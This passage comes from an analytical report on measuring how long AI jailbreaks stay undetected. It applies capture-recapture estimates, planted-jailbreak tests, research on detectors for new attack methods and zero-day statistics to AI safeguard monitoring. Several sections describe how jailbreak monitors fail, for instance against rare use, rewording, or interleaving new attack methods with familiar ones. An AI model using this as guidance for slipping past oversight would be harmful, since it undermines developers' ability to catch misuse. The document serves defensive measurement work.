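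Fixes and new jailbreaks shift the estimate in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel. If a developer fixes jailbreaks within days, the fixes will probably have a much larger effect than the new jailbreaks.

### Searches that find the same jailbreaks

Public posts make the two searches dependent. If someone posts a jailbreak on Reddit, a bounty hunter may submit it and customers may start using it, which gives the monitor more chances to catch it. This increases the overlap without making either search better at finding private jailbreaks, so the estimate is too low.

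Two searches can also tend to miss the same jailbreaks. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had eight AI models review 265 code changes, each containing a known security flaw. The models individually found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws, and all eight missed the same 23. Multiplying their miss rates suggests that, if their misses had been independent, no flaw would have escaped all eight.

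Their results are also a good test of capture-recapture because the true total is known. GPT-6 sol found 202 flaws and GPT-5.6 sol found 148, and both found 144 of the same ones. Chapman's formula gives a total of about 208, only two more than the 206 they found between them, but they had missed 59. These two models come from the same developer, so they are probably more alike than a bounty and a monitor. But a developer that uses one AI model for red-teaming and a related one for monitoring could also underestimate how many jailbreaks remain.

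Pairing an AI search with a human one may cause the opposite error. *PROBE* (2026) compared the bugs that AI coding agents find with the bugs that software maintainers fix. Across 28 types of bug, different runs of one agent, GPT-5.6 Luna, agreed with each other a median of 6.3 times as much as with the human list. If a monitor and human bounty hunters specialise in different jailbreaks, they will find few of the same ones, and the estimate will be too high. The same could happen if bounty hunters avoid jailbreaks that are already public because they expect no payment for them.

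### Jailbreaks that are hard to find

Capture-recapture with two searches assumes that every jailbreak is equally easy to find, or at least that the ones that are easy for one search to find aren't also easy for the other. But both searches will probably find the same easy jailbreaks and miss the hard ones. The overlap then mostly shows how thoroughly they have covered the easy jailbreaks, so the estimated total is too low.

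The counts in the example could easily come from a much larger population:

| | Total | Bounty finds | Monitoring finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy jailbreaks | 32 | 20 | 14 | 8.75 |
| Hard jailbreaks | 80 | 4 | 4 | 0.2 |
| All | 112 | 24 | 18 | About 9 |

The searches are independent within each group, but 79 jailbreaks remain unseen instead of 13.5, which would make the mean lag 215 days instead of 37. The developer could not detect this discrepancy from the three counts.

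*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) found a similar bias in estimates from inspections of real documents by software professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. The documents had 15 to 29 known defects, so each estimate could be checked against the true number. The estimates were generally too low, and no method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With three inspectors, even one of the better methods had a median error of −27%, and other methods occasionally gave wildly high totals.

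Briand and colleagues recommended a jackknife estimator, which allows for some defects being harder to find than others. A developer with only a bounty and a monitor has the equivalent of two inspectors, so this estimator probably won't make its count of undetected jailbreaks reliable.

Another approach is to separate easy defects from hard ones before estimating. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam tried this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* because the standard method underestimated the total. According to Briand and colleagues' review, separating the defects that more than 40% of inspectors had found from the rest improved the estimates but left them too low. Separating the defects that only one inspector had found made the estimates too high. A developer could group jailbreaks by something it can observe directly, such as whether they are universal,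 but with 33 jailbreaks each group would be small.

### Matching the finds

The overlap also depends on the rule for deciding when two prompts are the same jailbreak. A strict rule can miss true matches, which makes the estimate too high, while a loose rule can create false ones, which makes it too low. If the totals for the bounty and monitoring stay at 24 and 18, a change of four matches in either direction has a large effect:

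| Shared jailbreaks | Known | Estimated unseen | Implied mean lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37 | 41 | 100 days |
| 9 | 33 | 13.5 | 37 days |
| 13 | 29 | 4 | 12 days |

A looser rule would also merge some jailbreaks within each search, so the real effect could differ somewhat. It makes sense to report the count under several rules, as with the date of first use.

Matching reports across companies would be even harder. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a study of how organisations handle reports of AI flaws, found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, and no apparent machine-readable standard for sharing them. An outside researcher therefore usually can't tell whether two developers have received reports of the same jailbreak.

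### How often people rediscover software flaws

Software security offers some evidence on how often people find the same thing independently. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, collected 2,679 records of software vulnerabilities, almost all rated high or critical, and counted those that at least two parties had disclosed independently. The overall rate was 12.7%, but it varied a lot between products:

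| Software | Vulnerabilities | Rediscovered |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Android | 352 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 472 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 3.5% |

More than 60% of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android happened within about a month of the first report, and only 10 of Chrome's 195 rediscovered flaws had a gap of more than six months. *Agentic Fuzzing* describes a more recent case in which an AI tool found a flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, one day after V8's own automated testing had found it.

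These rates are probably too low, because people have little reason to report a flaw after the developer publishes a fix. Records are also incomplete. Two groups independently found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one. Other problems could make the rates too high. Some apparently independent finders may have followed the same public clues, and some people submit one flaw under several names to get more money.

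Critics of the first version of the study, published in July 2017, checked the Chrome records and found that many supposed rediscoveries were the same automated testing tool hitting the same flaw again. Herr and Schneier (2017) acknowledged the error in *What You See Is What You Get*. Their initial recount gave Chrome's rediscovery rate as 6–9%, depending on the time window, and the full revision in October gave it as 10.8%. They also withdrew a claim about how often others rediscover flaws that the US National Security Agency keeps secret, because nobody outside the government knows what those flaws are like.

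Critics also argued that automated tools make rediscovery look more common than it is among skilled people searching by hand. Herr and colleagues replied that attackers can use the same tools, so a flaw found by both Google's testing and an outsider should count as rediscovered. That seems right for estimating the risk from attackers in general, but much less convincing for flaws that only a few experts could find. For example, RAND estimated a rediscovery rate of only 5.8% a year for a private collection of zero-day exploits.

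Jailbreak reports need similar cleaning. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a later study of Chromium and Firefox, kept only the earliest report of a flaw from each source. It also excluded second records that Mozilla had opened to complete the first. A developer should likewise count an automated jailbreak search as one finder, however many times it succeeds.

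The 12.7% rate can't replace the missing data on jailbreaks. If the developer in the example assumed that the bounty found 21 of its 33 jailbreaks, monitoring found 16, and only 4 were found by both, it would estimate that about 41 remain unseen. But that estimate could be far too high, because the software rate is low partly because fixes discourage further reports. People may also rediscover jailbreaks more often than software flaws, since trying prompts usually takes less specialist skill than analysing code.

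### Using three or more searches

With a third search, the developer can check whether some pairs of searches overlap more than they should. Suppose it adds threat intelligence to the example, which brings the number of known jailbreaks to 39:

| Found by | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|
| Bounty only | 11 |
| Monitoring only | 6 |
| Threat intelligence only | 6 |
| Bounty and monitoring only | 5 |
| Bounty and threat intelligence only | 4 |
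| Monitoring and threat intelligence only | 3 |
| All three | 4 |

A log-linear model treats the logarithm of each expected count as a sum of terms. There is one term for each search, and the analyst can add one for each pair that tends to find the same jailbreaks. With all three pairs included, the estimate is:

unseen = (product of the three "only one search" counts × count for all three) ÷ (product of the three "only two searches" counts)

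This gives (11 × 6 × 6 × 4) ÷ (5 × 4 × 3), or about 26 unseen jailbreaks. A model that assumes independent searches gives about 11.

The developer can't tell from the data which model is right. The independent model predicts the seven counts nearly as well with three fewer terms, so it would score better on the usual statistical criteria. But with only 39 jailbreaks, a real dependence could easily go unnoticed. The larger model also assumes that any dependence is between pairs, which the developer can't check without knowing the missing count.

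*Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) discusses another difficulty with small samples. If no jailbreak falls into one of the combinations, some terms in the model can become undefined. In this example, if the count for monitoring and threat intelligence were zero, the calculation would require dividing by zero.

### A lower bound from repeated reports

A developer can also use the number of times that different people report each jailbreak. If f₁ jailbreaks have one report and f₂ have two, the statistician Anne Chao's lower bound is:

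unseen ≥ f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂)

Suppose the 24 bounty jailbreaks came from 42 independent reports, with 12 jailbreaks reported once, 6 twice and 6 three times. The lower bound is then 12² ÷ (2 × 6) = 12 unseen jailbreaks. This would be a reasonable estimate of the number left if all jailbreaks were equally easy to find. It is a lower bound because more than 12 probably remain if some are much harder to find.

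The estimate is a lower bound on average, and only if people keep reporting duplicates. If three of the second finders had not reported theirs because they expected no payment, 15 jailbreaks would have one report and 3 would have two. This would inflate the estimate to 37.5. Copied reports make it too low.

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies Chao's bound to prompts written to improve a model's performance. It cautions that the estimate covers only what the same sampling process could still find. An estimate based on a bounty therefore excludes jailbreaks that no participant would look for.

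The number of unseen jailbreaks also isn't the same as the risk of meeting one. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, point out that ten software defects in an obscure menu may affect fewer users than one on the sign-in screen. They use a simpler ratio:

chance that the next report is of something new ≤ f₁ ÷ total reports

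For the bounty, this is 12 ÷ 42, or 29%. Bounty hunters may prefer unusual jailbreaks, so to calculate it for actual misuse, the developer would need a sample of accounts that use jailbreaks. The monitor can't supply a fair sample, because it catches some jailbreaks more easily than others.

This bound also holds only on average, so 29% isn't a guaranteed maximum. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 encounters, the ratio was below the true chance 47% of the time.

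### Counting jailbreaks after each fix

Removal models avoid the need for rediscovery. They estimate the total from how quickly the number of new finds falls as the developer removes the old ones. If two equal rounds of testing find c₁ and then c₂ jailbreaks, and each round finds the same share of those present:

total at the start = c₁² ÷ (c₁ − c₂)

Suppose the first round finds 20 jailbreaks, the developer fixes them, and the second round finds 12 more. The estimated total is 20² ÷ (20 − 12) = 50, which leaves 18 undetected after both rounds.

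If the second round had more testers and found 15, the estimate would be 80. Effort can change quickly. *MobileCybench* (2026) cites HackerOne figures showing that vulnerability submissions have more than doubled since early 2026. New jailbreaks arriving between rounds also make the estimate too high. If the first round removes the easy jailbreaks, the second will find fewer for the same effort, and the estimate will be too low.

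Ecologists use open-population models for animal populations that change through births, deaths and migration. These models estimate arrivals and departures as well as the total, so they would suit a steady flow of jailbreaks better. But they need several periods of searching and enough repeated finds to tell a jailbreak that has disappeared from one that the searches missed. A developer that fixes every jailbreak within days will have few repeated finds. It could count later attempts to use a blocked jailbreak, but only if an unchanged copy of the old monitor would have caught them, because a monitor retrained on that jailbreak is no longer an independent search.

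### Testing a frozen model

The cleanest solution is to keep an unpatched copy of the model and its safeguards and have several teams test it separately. The developer can then fix the public version immediately without changing which prompts work on the copy. The population of jailbreaks is therefore closed, although public posts and better tools may still affect which ones the teams find.

This seems practical because Anthropic's bounty participants already work on a separate copy of the service. The developer would have to pay for duplicate finds, because teams would otherwise have little reason to report them. It would also need to restrict access to a model with known holes and stop teams from sharing their results. Given Briand and colleagues' results, at least four teams with different methods would be better than two.

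The count would cover jailbreaks these teams could find, whether or not anybody is using them. To estimate a detection lag from it, the developer would also need to know what share of them people use on the public model. It could search its logs to measure that share for the jailbreaks the teams found, then apply it to the unseen ones. But the unseen ones are probably harder to find, so attackers may use a smaller share of them.

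## Testing detection with planted jailbreaks and simulated traffic

A developer has to infer from logs, posts and reports when people first used a jailbreak, but in a test it can know the date by arranging the first use itself. Authorised testers start using a jailbreak on a recorded day without telling the monitoring team, and the developer measures how long the team takes to notice. Researchers run an easier version of this test by giving a detector a stream of stored prompts and recording where in the stream the attacks begin.

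### Planting jailbreaks on the live service

Suppose testers plant 20 different jailbreaks and the monitoring team notices 14 within 30 days. The detection share is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 88%. If the true share were 46%, the team would notice 14 or more only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 88%, the team would notice 14 or fewer about as rarely. Even if the team noticed all 20, the interval would include a true miss rate of one in six. Testers would need to plant about 80 jailbreaks to narrow the interval to ten points on either side of a 70% estimate.

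The six missed jailbreaks have lags of more than 30 days, so they are right-censored, like jailbreaks already in use when the logs begin. If the other 14 took eight days on average, fitting an exponential distribution to all 20 gives:

mean lag = (14 × 8 + 6 × 30) ÷ 14 = 20.9 days

This assumes that the team would eventually notice every jailbreak, but it may be unable to detect some of them. Running the test for longer helps distinguish these two cases. If the exponential model is right, the team will probably notice at least five of the remaining six in another 60 days. If it notices none, a single mean is misleading, and the developer should report that monitoring caught 70% after an average of eight days and seems unable to detect the rest.

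The developer can also use planted jailbreaks to check methods for estimating a start date. After the test, the developer gives an analyst the logs but not the start dates, and the analyst estimates a 95% interval for each one. If the intervals are reliable, about 19 of the 20 should contain the true date, and 15 or fewer would do so in only about one in 400 such tests.

Testers have to behave like the people the developer is worried about. Suppose each use of a jailbreak has a 2% chance of leading to detection. A tester who uses it ten times a day for 30 days will almost certainly be detected, but someone who uses it once that month has a 98% chance of going undetected. Testers can also give themselves away by opening all their accounts on the same day or paying with company cards.

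The developer must confirm that each planted jailbreak worked, because a monitor that doesn't flag a refused prompt hasn't missed a jailbreak. An automated judge can help. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* compared six judges with human labels and found that JADES performed best overall.

The most serious objection to planting jailbreaks is that someone at the company knowingly leaves a working jailbreak open for 30 days. The developer could avoid this by fixing the public model immediately and keeping only the test accounts on the unfixed version. Whoever makes the fix would have to hide it from the monitoring team, and nobody could retrain the monitor on that jailbreak until the test ended.

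### Monitoring bounty hunters

Bounty programs provide ready-made traffic for this test, because the developer knows the traffic contains attacks and can see when each one succeeded. In May 2025, Anthropic said it would run its monitoring classifiers on its bounty systems to keep assessing how well the classifiers identified people bypassing its defences.

Results from this plan are hard to find. Anthropic's account of Fable 5's safeguards doesn't give the share of jailbreaks that offline monitoring detects. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports detailed red-teaming results, but for Anthropic's real-time classifiers. Anthropic later decided to put less effort into offline monitoring for biological and chemical threats, which may have made the plan a lower priority.

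The red-teaming results suggest that a bounty would supply few strong jailbreaks for such a test. Across three versions of the safeguards, participants sent about 1.5 million queries and found 20 high-risk jailbreaks. Each got the model to answer more than five of the eight target questions in at least half as much detail as an unguarded model. If a monitor had caught 14 of the 20, the interval for its detection rate would again run from 46% to 88%.

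A bounty would probably also make the monitor look better than it is. Participants sent about 75,000 queries for every high-risk jailbreak, and a monitor can flag someone for failed attempts alone. A criminal who buys a finished jailbreak doesn't make those failed attempts. A bounty may also miss the hardest attacks. For one of the three versions, no participant found a jailbreak that got it to answer all eight questions in detail similar to an unguarded model's. Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

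Developers can't use bounty traffic to measure false alarms either, because nearly everyone in it is attacking the model. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, Anthropic ran its 2025 challenge on a demo version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A monitor that flagged every user of the demo would have caught every jailbreak but would be useless on ordinary customer traffic.

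### Detectors tested as jailbreaks change

*JailbreaksOverTime* tested detectors on 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones, arranged by date, although most of the jailbreaks' dates were simulated from votes on a website. The researchers trained one detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged. They retrained another every week:

| Detector | Jailbreaks missed | False alarm rate |
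|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard, from Meta | 13.1% | 1% |
| Trained once | 2.0% | 1% |
| Trained once | 4.2% | 0.1% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.2% | 1% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Active monitoring | 4.1% of successful ones, 18.5% of all attempts | 1% |

The unchanged detector's miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%, which these averages don't show. The other detector was retrained on its own labels for each week's prompts, which were assumed to be correct. It did as well as a detector retrained on correct human labels, which would be far too expensive to produce for real traffic.

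The benefit of retraining also depends on a good first detector. When the researchers started with one week of human labels instead of a month and retrained monthly, the detector missed 4.4% of jailbreaks at a false alarm rate of 0.3%. A detector they never retrained missed 4.5%. They also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector or try to evade it.

In a similar test, Anthropic divided about 16,000 prompts from its red-teaming into an earlier and a later half. Training a classifier on machine-written variations of the earlier half cut the success rate of attacks in the later half from 11% to 0.53%. But the false alarm rate on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

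Active monitoring, described earlier, extracts a suspected exploit and tries it with other harmful requests. It did worse than the retrained detector on familiar jailbreaks but much better on GCG and AutoDAN, two automated attacks that were absent from the data. Among prompts that produced harmful answers, active monitoring caught 79% of the GCG attacks and 51% of the AutoDAN attacks, while the retrained detector caught 14% and 10%.

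These shares also give a rough estimate of the delay before the first alert. The formula is the one for the delay before a log search's first hit, with recall replaced by the chance that the monitor flags each use. For an AutoDAN jailbreak used once every two days, the average delay would be 18 days with the retrained detector and about two days with active monitoring. With one use a month, the average delays would be 270 and 29 days.

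However, the formula treats each use as an independent chance of detection. A detector that catches 10% of prompts might instead catch every use of one exploit in ten, starting with the first, and never catch the other nine. A developer can find out which pattern is closer to the truth by testing each exploit with many payloads and reporting a separate detection rate for each.

### Noticing an unfamiliar attack method

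In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (October 2026), Qian, Cui and colleagues asked the narrower question of how soon a detector can tell that prompts in a stream made up entirely of attacks have started coming from a method it has never seen. They used 11 attack methods and held out one at a time as the unseen method. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) also simulates novelty by testing detectors on unseen types of jailbreak.

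For each prompt, Qian and colleagues recorded the target model's internal activity and measured how unusual it would be for each known method. They compared two main detectors. Persist-3 averages this evidence over the last ten prompts and raises an alarm if even the best-matching known method fits poorly three times in a row. SR-DKW accumulates evidence over the whole stream.

The main test used streams of 1,000 prompts that switched to the unseen method halfway through. Persist-3 detected 45.8% of these switches and SR-DKW detected 64.8%. Neither raised a false alarm on any of the 1,835 streams that kept to one known method. The delays come from a separate test, with 40 prompts before the switch and 40 after it:

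| | Persist-3 | SR-DKW |
|---|---|---|
| Switches detected | 46.6% | 69.3% |
| Mean delay when detected | 8.94 attack prompts | 12.19 attack prompts |
| Rough mean if each miss counts as 40 prompts | 26 | 21 |

Persist-3 looks faster if the comparison includes only the switches that each detector caught. Including the misses, as in the last row, reverses the order. Qian and colleagues warn that measuring only the caught switches biases the delays. The detector rarely catches methods that resemble a known one, and when it does, it is often because an alarm went off early by chance.

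These delays are measured in attack prompts, not days. A script could send nine prompts in a minute, while someone who uses a jailbreak once a month would take most of a year to send that many. Other studies use smaller units. *TERM* (2026) measures "early detection" in steps within the handling of a single prompt, and its monitor caught 65% of attack prompts by step 4 and 77% by step 32.

The stream in Qian and colleagues' test also contains no ordinary conversations, so in practice something else would first have to pick out the attacks. An alarm means that a method looks new, whether or not it works. An attacker can also hide a new method among familiar ones. Persist-3 detected 45% of the stretches of unseen methods when the stream alternated between unseen and known methods every 12 prompts, but only 8% when it alternated every three.

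### From an alert to a person who recognises the jailbreak

An alert may come long before the developer recognises that a jailbreak works, especially if most alerts are false.

About one prompt in six in the *JailbreaksOverTime* data is a jailbreak. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the retrained detector would flag nearly all 3,900 jailbreaks and only about 20 harmless prompts, so a reviewer could trust almost every alert. If a service instead had ten million conversations a day and 100 of them contained jailbreaks, the same detector would flag nearly all of the 100, along with about 10,000 harmless conversations.

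If staff can read 200 of these alerts a day, chosen at random, each real one has about a 2% chance of being read. For a jailbreak used once every two days, the detector would almost always flag the first use, but staff would first read one of its alerts about 100 days later, on average. Reading the most suspicious alerts first, or grouping alerts that share an exploit, could shorten this wait considerably. A planted test should record both when the first alert occurs and when someone understands it.

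Some alerts never reach anyone, as happened on Anthropic's contractor platforms. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and that finding the gap made Anthropic think similar unknown problems were more likely. An openly dangerous request planted there in the first week, even without a jailbreak, would probably have exposed the gap, because it should have triggered a block and a flag. A developer could send such a request through every product and platform each week, which would take much less work than planting 20 new jailbreaks.

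## What zero-day exploits and network intrusions can and cannot tell us

A developer that has dates for only a few jailbreaks of its own models might borrow figures from software security, where researchers have measured how long attackers use secret flaws and how long intruders stay in a network before anyone notices. The published figures range from nine days to almost seven years, mostly because they measure different things.

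### Three durations that are easy to confuse

A zero-day is a software flaw that has no public fix, usually because the software's maker doesn't know about it. The name refers to the number of days the maker has had to respond. In software, an exploit is the code that takes advantage of a flaw. At least three different durations end when the public learns of a zero-day:

| Duration | When it starts | Nearest equivalent for a jailbreak |
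|---|---|---|
| Age of the flaw | A programmer writes the faulty code | Age of the weakness in the model's safeguards |
| Private life of the exploit | Someone secretly finds the flaw | Time since someone worked out the jailbreak |
| Attacks before disclosure | Attackers first use the exploit | Detection lag |

Software flaws can be very old. *Zero Day Attacks* (Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju, 2026) mentions a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg, both of which Anthropic's Mythos model found. Log4Shell existed for more than eight years before its disclosure. These ages don't show how long anyone exploited the flaws, because a flaw does no harm while nobody knows about it.

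### Attacks that lasted 312 days on average

The best evidence on how long attacks last before disclosure comes from Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*. They worked at the antivirus company Symantec, which had been recording the programs that customers downloaded since February 2008, including programs that nobody yet knew were malicious. The record covered 11 million computers whose owners had agreed to share this data. The researchers used it to look for attacks that had happened before each flaw became public:

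1. List the publicly disclosed flaws in Windows and in software written for it.
2. Find the antivirus signatures that detect malware exploiting each flaw.
3. Collect the hashes of all the files that those signatures had caught.
4. Search the download record for the same hashes, and treat the earliest download as the start of the attack.
5. Count the flaw as a zero-day if that download came before the flaw's disclosure.

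"Before We Knew It" (Bilge and Dumitraş, 2012) searched old records of files downloaded to users' computers for attacks on vulnerabilities that were disclosed later, much as a developer might search old conversations for a newly detected jailbreak. It found 18 zero-days, 11 of which were not previously known to have been exploited before disclosure. The attacks had lasted between 19 days and 30 months, with a mean of 312 days and a median of eight months.

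Public vulnerability databases gave an exploit release date for only four of the 18 flaws. Each date was within a day of the flaw's disclosure, although malicious files had by then been circulating for 8 to 30 months. Anyone who relied on the databases would have concluded that the attacks began around disclosure.

The 312-day mean doesn't quite match the dates in the paper. Subtracting each flaw's start date from its disclosure date gives a mean of 360 days and a median of 277. The estimate is imprecise anyway, since the 95% interval for the mean would run from about 240 to 480 days if the 18 flaws were a random sample.

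Bilge and Dumitras describe their durations as lower bounds because some attacks may have started before the download record did. Two of the 18 attacks first appear in February 2008, the month the record begins. Treating those two durations as minimums and fitting an exponential distribution raises the mean from 360 days to 405. The flaws disclosed in 2008 and 2009 have a mean duration of 213 days, compared with 544 for those disclosed in 2010 and 2011. Attackers may have become better at hiding, but the record was also too short to show a long attack on a flaw disclosed in 2008.

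Other errors could make the start dates too early or too late. Eight of the flaws affected no more than three of the 11 million computers before disclosure, so the first victim was quite possibly outside the sample. Some of the signatures cover a whole family of malware, and if one also matched an older version that didn't yet contain the exploit, the attack would appear to start too early. A download also doesn't prove that the attack worked.

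The method missed most of the known zero-days. Symantec's analysts had reported 43 over the same period (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013, *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*). (The 2012 paper gives a total of 31, but its yearly counts add up to 43.) Only seven of the 18 flaws the method found were already known as zero-days, so it caught at most about a sixth of the known cases. It tended to miss attacks through websites, exploits hidden in documents, malware whose files kept changing, and attacks on a few chosen organisations. A jailbreak that one person keeps private and rewords before every use is more like these missed cases than the 18.

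The durations also end at public disclosure, which may come well after the software's maker has found out. Bilge and Dumitras say it is usually impossible to determine when the maker learned of a flaw. They cite earlier research that found someone had discovered 80% of flaws from 2007 more than 30 days before disclosure. As an estimate of how long the maker took to find out, 312 days may therefore be too long by a month or more, even though the start dates may be too late.

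### How long an exploit stays secret

A much longer figure comes from Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report from the research organisation RAND. They obtained data on 207 exploits from a private group of exploit developers, which they call BUSBY. For each exploit, they measured the time from the group's discovery of the flaw to its public disclosure by someone else. Many of the flaws were still secret, so they used survival analysis on the 127 exploits with suitable records:

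| Measure | Time from private discovery |
|---|---|
| A quarter of the exploits had become public | 1.51 years |
| Half had become public | 5.07 years |
| Three quarters had become public | 9.53 years |
| Estimated mean | 6.9 years (95% interval 5.4 to 8.8) |

The mean partly depends on how Ablon and Bogart treated exploits that outlasted the study. They assumed an exponential distribution to extend the survival curve beyond their data.

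These lifetimes would be poor estimates of a detection lag because they start when someone finds the flaw. The group then needed a median of 22 days to build a working exploit, and a customer might never use it. One team of exploit developers estimated that half of its exploits went unused.

Even when customers used exploits, this apparently didn't lead to discovery. None of the people Ablon and Bogart interviewed believed one of their flaws had become public because a customer used it, though they rarely knew what their customers did. They said most of their exploits stopped working because programmers changed the code for unrelated reasons, much as a model update can accidentally block a jailbreak. The survival analysis left out 21 exploits that had ended this way. Treating them as right-censored would probably have made the estimated mean longer.

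Ablon and Bogart also estimated how often someone else finds and discloses a flaw that the group is keeping secret. They divided the 14 years into intervals of equal length and removed the exploits that had become public at the end of each one. The result depends heavily on the length of the interval:

| Interval | Exploits that became public |
|---|---|
| 90 days | 0.87% (median) |
| 365 days | 5.76% (median) |
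| 14 years | About 40% |

With 30-day intervals the median is zero, because in most of them nobody disclosed anything.

Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* describes the 365-day figure, 5.76%, as the risk of independent discovery within one year. That is hard to reconcile with a mean exploit life of 6.9 years. At a constant hazard, a 6.9-year mean implies that about 13.5% of the remaining exploits become public each year, while an annual risk of 5.76% implies a mean life of about 17 years. The two calculations use different sets of exploits. The 5.76% is also the median of annual figures whose standard deviation is larger than the median. An analyst who wants a hazard rate should take it from the survival analysis.

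Herr and colleagues' 12.7% rediscovery rate covers flaws that several parties had disclosed, while Ablon and Bogart measured the overlap between one private collection of flaws and public knowledge. Neither study shows how often two attackers secretly hold the same flaw, which would be the better comparison for a jailbreak that two criminals find separately.

It isn't clear how typical the BUSBY exploits are. Lawfare calls the dataset small and potentially idiosyncratic. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quotes an exploit seller, Brown, who puts the average life closer to one year, with a maximum of three. Seven exploits in Ablon and Bogart's data relied on flaws bought from outsiders and later became public after an average of 521 days, which is closer to Brown's estimate.

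### Why 34 days is not a fall from 312

In May 2026, Jibunoh and colleagues published an analysis of 937 zero-days from several public lists. They reported a "zero-day window" with a mean of 34.2 days, a median of 9 and a range of 1 to 834, and compared these figures with Bilge and Dumitras's mean. Their mean is about a ninth of Bilge and Dumitras's, but this doesn't necessarily mean that defenders now catch zero-days nine times as fast.

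But the two studies seem to measure different parts of the timeline. Jibunoh and colleagues took their window from "patch timelines" without defining when it starts. The lists they used give dates for a flaw's discovery and its patch, and they describe their results by how soon a patch followed disclosure. Their window therefore seems to measure repair time, which starts at about the point where Bilge and Dumitras stopped counting.

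Suppose attackers start exploiting a flaw on day 0, the software's maker learns of it on day 300, and the maker announces and patches it on day 309. Bilge and Dumitras's method would give a duration of 309 days, while the time from discovery to patch would be nine days. Both figures would be correct, but they measure different periods of exposure, so neither is an update of the other.

In one of the lists, from the website ZERO-DAY.cz, 71.3% of flaws had a patch the same day. A likely explanation is that many makers announce a flaw only when they have a patch ready. Such a window therefore reveals little about attacks, and the figure can't mean that most of them lasted less than a day.

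The paper also reports that 47.7% of flaws, "63 out of 344", had a patch within seven days, but 63 out of 344 is 18%. The count is probably the mistake, since 164 out of 344 would give 47.7% and fit better with a median of nine days.

Even if the lists recorded when attacks began, their cases would differ from those in Bilge and Dumitras's study. A zero-day enters the lists after somebody notices attackers exploiting it, while most of the zero-days in the Symantec data had escaped notice. The lists also cover later years and more kinds of software. These figures can't show whether attacks before disclosure have become shorter since 2011, though they may well have.

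### How long intruders stay in a network

Dwell time is the number of days an attacker spends in a victim's network before anyone detects the intrusion. Mean time to detect is the average delay before detection over many incidents. Some organisations measure this delay from the break-in, and others from the first suspicious event in their logs.

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026*, an annual report from Google's incident-response business, gives a median dwell time of 14 days for intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025. Victims found 52% of the intrusions themselves, outsiders notified them of 34%, and the attackers told them about the remaining 14%, often to demand a ransom. The median was nine days for intrusions that victims found and 25 days for those that outsiders reported.

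The gap between nine and 25 days could arise even if outsiders aren't slow. Once a victim finds an intrusion in the first week, outsiders can no longer report it, so they tend to report intrusions that have already lasted longer. For the same reason, bounty hunters may report older jailbreaks than a monitor finds, even if the hunters are just as quick.

According to SecurityWeek, the median dwell time was 146 days in 2015, 10 in 2023 and 11 in 2024. Defenders have probably improved since 2015, but a change in the kinds of attack could also explain some of the fall. For example, suppose every ransomware intrusion lasts five days and every spying intrusion lasts 150:

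| | Ransomware cases | Spying cases | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 40 | 60 | 150 days | 92 days |
| Second year | 120 | 60 | 5 days | 53 days |

The median falls by 97%, although the spies stay as long as before. The mean falls less because the long cases still raise it. Mandiant sees a similar divide in real intrusions, where criminal groups aim for immediate impact while sophisticated spies and malicious insiders try to stay hidden for as long as possible. If developers catch many amateur jailbreaks within a day, the median could likewise be short even though dangerous ones still last for months.

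Both statistics leave out intrusions that nobody has detected. Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu (2016), in *A Survey on Security Metrics*, distinguish between whether a computer is compromised and whether the defender observes that it is. Dwell time covers only compromises that somebody eventually recognises, so the median would go up if investigators got better at finding old intrusions. The rise from 11 days to 14 could mean that defenders became slower, or that they found more intrusions of the kind they used to miss.

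Dwell time is also measured separately for each victim. Its closest equivalent for jailbreaks is the delay between an account's first successful use and its first flag. A jailbreak with many users gives the developer more chances to catch it. If ten accounts started using one on the same day, and each had an independent, exponentially distributed delay averaging 20 days, the first flag would come after two days on average. In network security, though, a company can discover an intruder without learning which flaw the intruder exploited, so a zero-day can stay hidden even when dwell times are short.

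### Testing the comparison assumption by assumption

These comparisons assume that the flaw being measured is fixed. A software flaw stays the same until someone changes the code, and it usually has an identifying number once it is public. A jailbreak has no such number, and its start date depends on which prompts the analyst counts as versions of it. Some models are also replaced quickly. Anthropic released a successor to Fable 5 after 83 days, so no jailbreak could have gone undetected for 312 days while Fable 5 was the newest Fable model.

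Bilge and Dumitras could find when long attacks began because Symantec had kept about four years of records. With a 30-day log, they could have measured only the 19-day attack. They would have known only that the other 17 lasted at least 30 days. A developer with similarly short logs therefore can't tell whether jailbreaks last as long as these attacks did.

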